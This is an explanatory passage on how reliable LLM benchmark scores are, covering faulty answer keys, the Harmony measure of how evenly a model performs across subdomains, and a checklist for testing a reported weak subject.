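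These gains may be somewhat overstated. The people and models who proposed repairs could see earlier model responses, which may have shifted some answer keys toward the answers models tend to give. The figures for each subject also partly reflect the auditors' expertise. Among the questions that failed the first check, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities were uncertain rather than wrong. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

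When Zhai and colleagues corrected faulty problem statements, the models' average confidence on those questions also rose, by 2 to 11 points depending on the model. Some of the doubt that models express in a subject may therefore be a reasonable response to badly written questions. Calibration improved too, with GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions falling from 63 to 28 on a 100-point scale.

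### Harmony: how evenly a model performs

Even when the answer key has no errors, an overall score can be misleading if one topic dominates the questions. Suppose a science test is 70% biology and 10% each of chemistry, physics and geography. Model A answers 90% of the biology questions correctly and half of the questions in each other subject, while model B answers 75% correctly in every subject. A scores higher overall, 78% to 75%. If the four subjects counted equally, B would score higher, 75% to 60%.

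Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called *Harmony* to detect such problems. It describes how evenly a model performs over a benchmark's subdomains, on a scale from 0 to 1. To find the subdomains, their software groups questions for which the model spreads its probability over tokens in a similar way. It chooses between 2 and 20 groups. Let $w_i$ be the share of questions in group $i$, $a_i$ the model's accuracy there, and $\mu$ its overall accuracy. Each group gets a score for how close its accuracy is to the overall figure:

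$$K_i=\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right)$$

The bandwidth $b$ depends on how much accuracy typically varies between the groups. Multiplying each closeness score by the group's size and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the weights $p_i$. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, divided by its maximum for $k$ groups:

$$p_i=\frac{w_iK_i}{\sum_j w_jK_j},\qquad \text{Harmony}=-\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\ln p_i$$

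Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 open-weight models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA. They consider a benchmark more reliable if its Harmony is high on average and varies little between models. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology overshadows physics, chemistry and geography, much as in the example above.

They then removed questions that were very similar to others, up to half of the questions in low-Harmony benchmarks and as few as 5% in high-Harmony ones. Accuracy changed significantly on the low-Harmony benchmarks but stayed stable on the others. This supports the idea that a dominant topic had distorted the scores, although removing more questions also makes larger changes more likely.

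A low Harmony value does not show whether the test or the model is uneven. If a model is equally accurate in four groups, but one group contains 70% of the questions and the others 10% each, Harmony is 0.68 because of a fault in the test's coverage. If the groups are the same size but the model's accuracy is 90%, 80%, 70% and 40%, Harmony is 0.69, which may be a true finding about the model.

Harmony can also miss large differences in accuracy between subjects. Uzunoğlu and colleagues give the example of a model with 90% accuracy in microbiology and 50% in plant biology. If the two groups are equal in size, both accuracies are 20 points from the average, so the weights are equal and Harmony is a perfect 1. The groups also have no subject names and can differ from model to model. A low Harmony score is therefore a reason to be cautious about an average, but finding a weak subject still requires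 the accuracy for each subject.

The results do suggest that some of the unevenness comes from the models. Larger Llama and Qwen models had lower Harmony than smaller ones in the same family, while larger Gemma and OLMo models had higher Harmony. All the models were tested on the same questions, although the questions were not grouped the same way in every case.

### Checks on a reported weak subject

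A reader with access to the questions and answers can test a claim that a model is weak in, say, law:

1. Take 30 answers marked wrong in law and 30 in a subject where the model looks strong, and mix them. Have experts answer each question before they see the key or the model's answer. If none of the 30 law questions is faulty, the test is probably to blame for no more than about 10% of the marked errors there.
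2. Apply the same rule for removing faulty questions to every subject, then recalculate. Cleaning only the law questions would raise the law score alone.
3. Look at the raw responses for refusals, missing confidence values and correct answers in an unexpected wording. Faults of this kind changed results in both the Atlas and Cacioli's trivia study.
4. Compare models of similar overall accuracy. If all of them drop in law, the cause may be the test or a gap they share. If only one drops, wrong keys are a less likely explanation, because they would have cost the others points too.
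5. Count the errors behind any claim about confidence. With fewer than ten, one or two wrong keys can change the AUROC considerably.
6. Divide law into topics, such as contracts and criminal law, and give each equal weight. If the weakness disappears, it came from the mix of questions or from a single topic.
7. Find out whether the developers removed easy questions. If they did, a low score in law compared with history may reflect the filter.
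8. Write new law questions from different sources, along with new questions in another subject for comparison. If the model is still clearly worse at law, the original questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.
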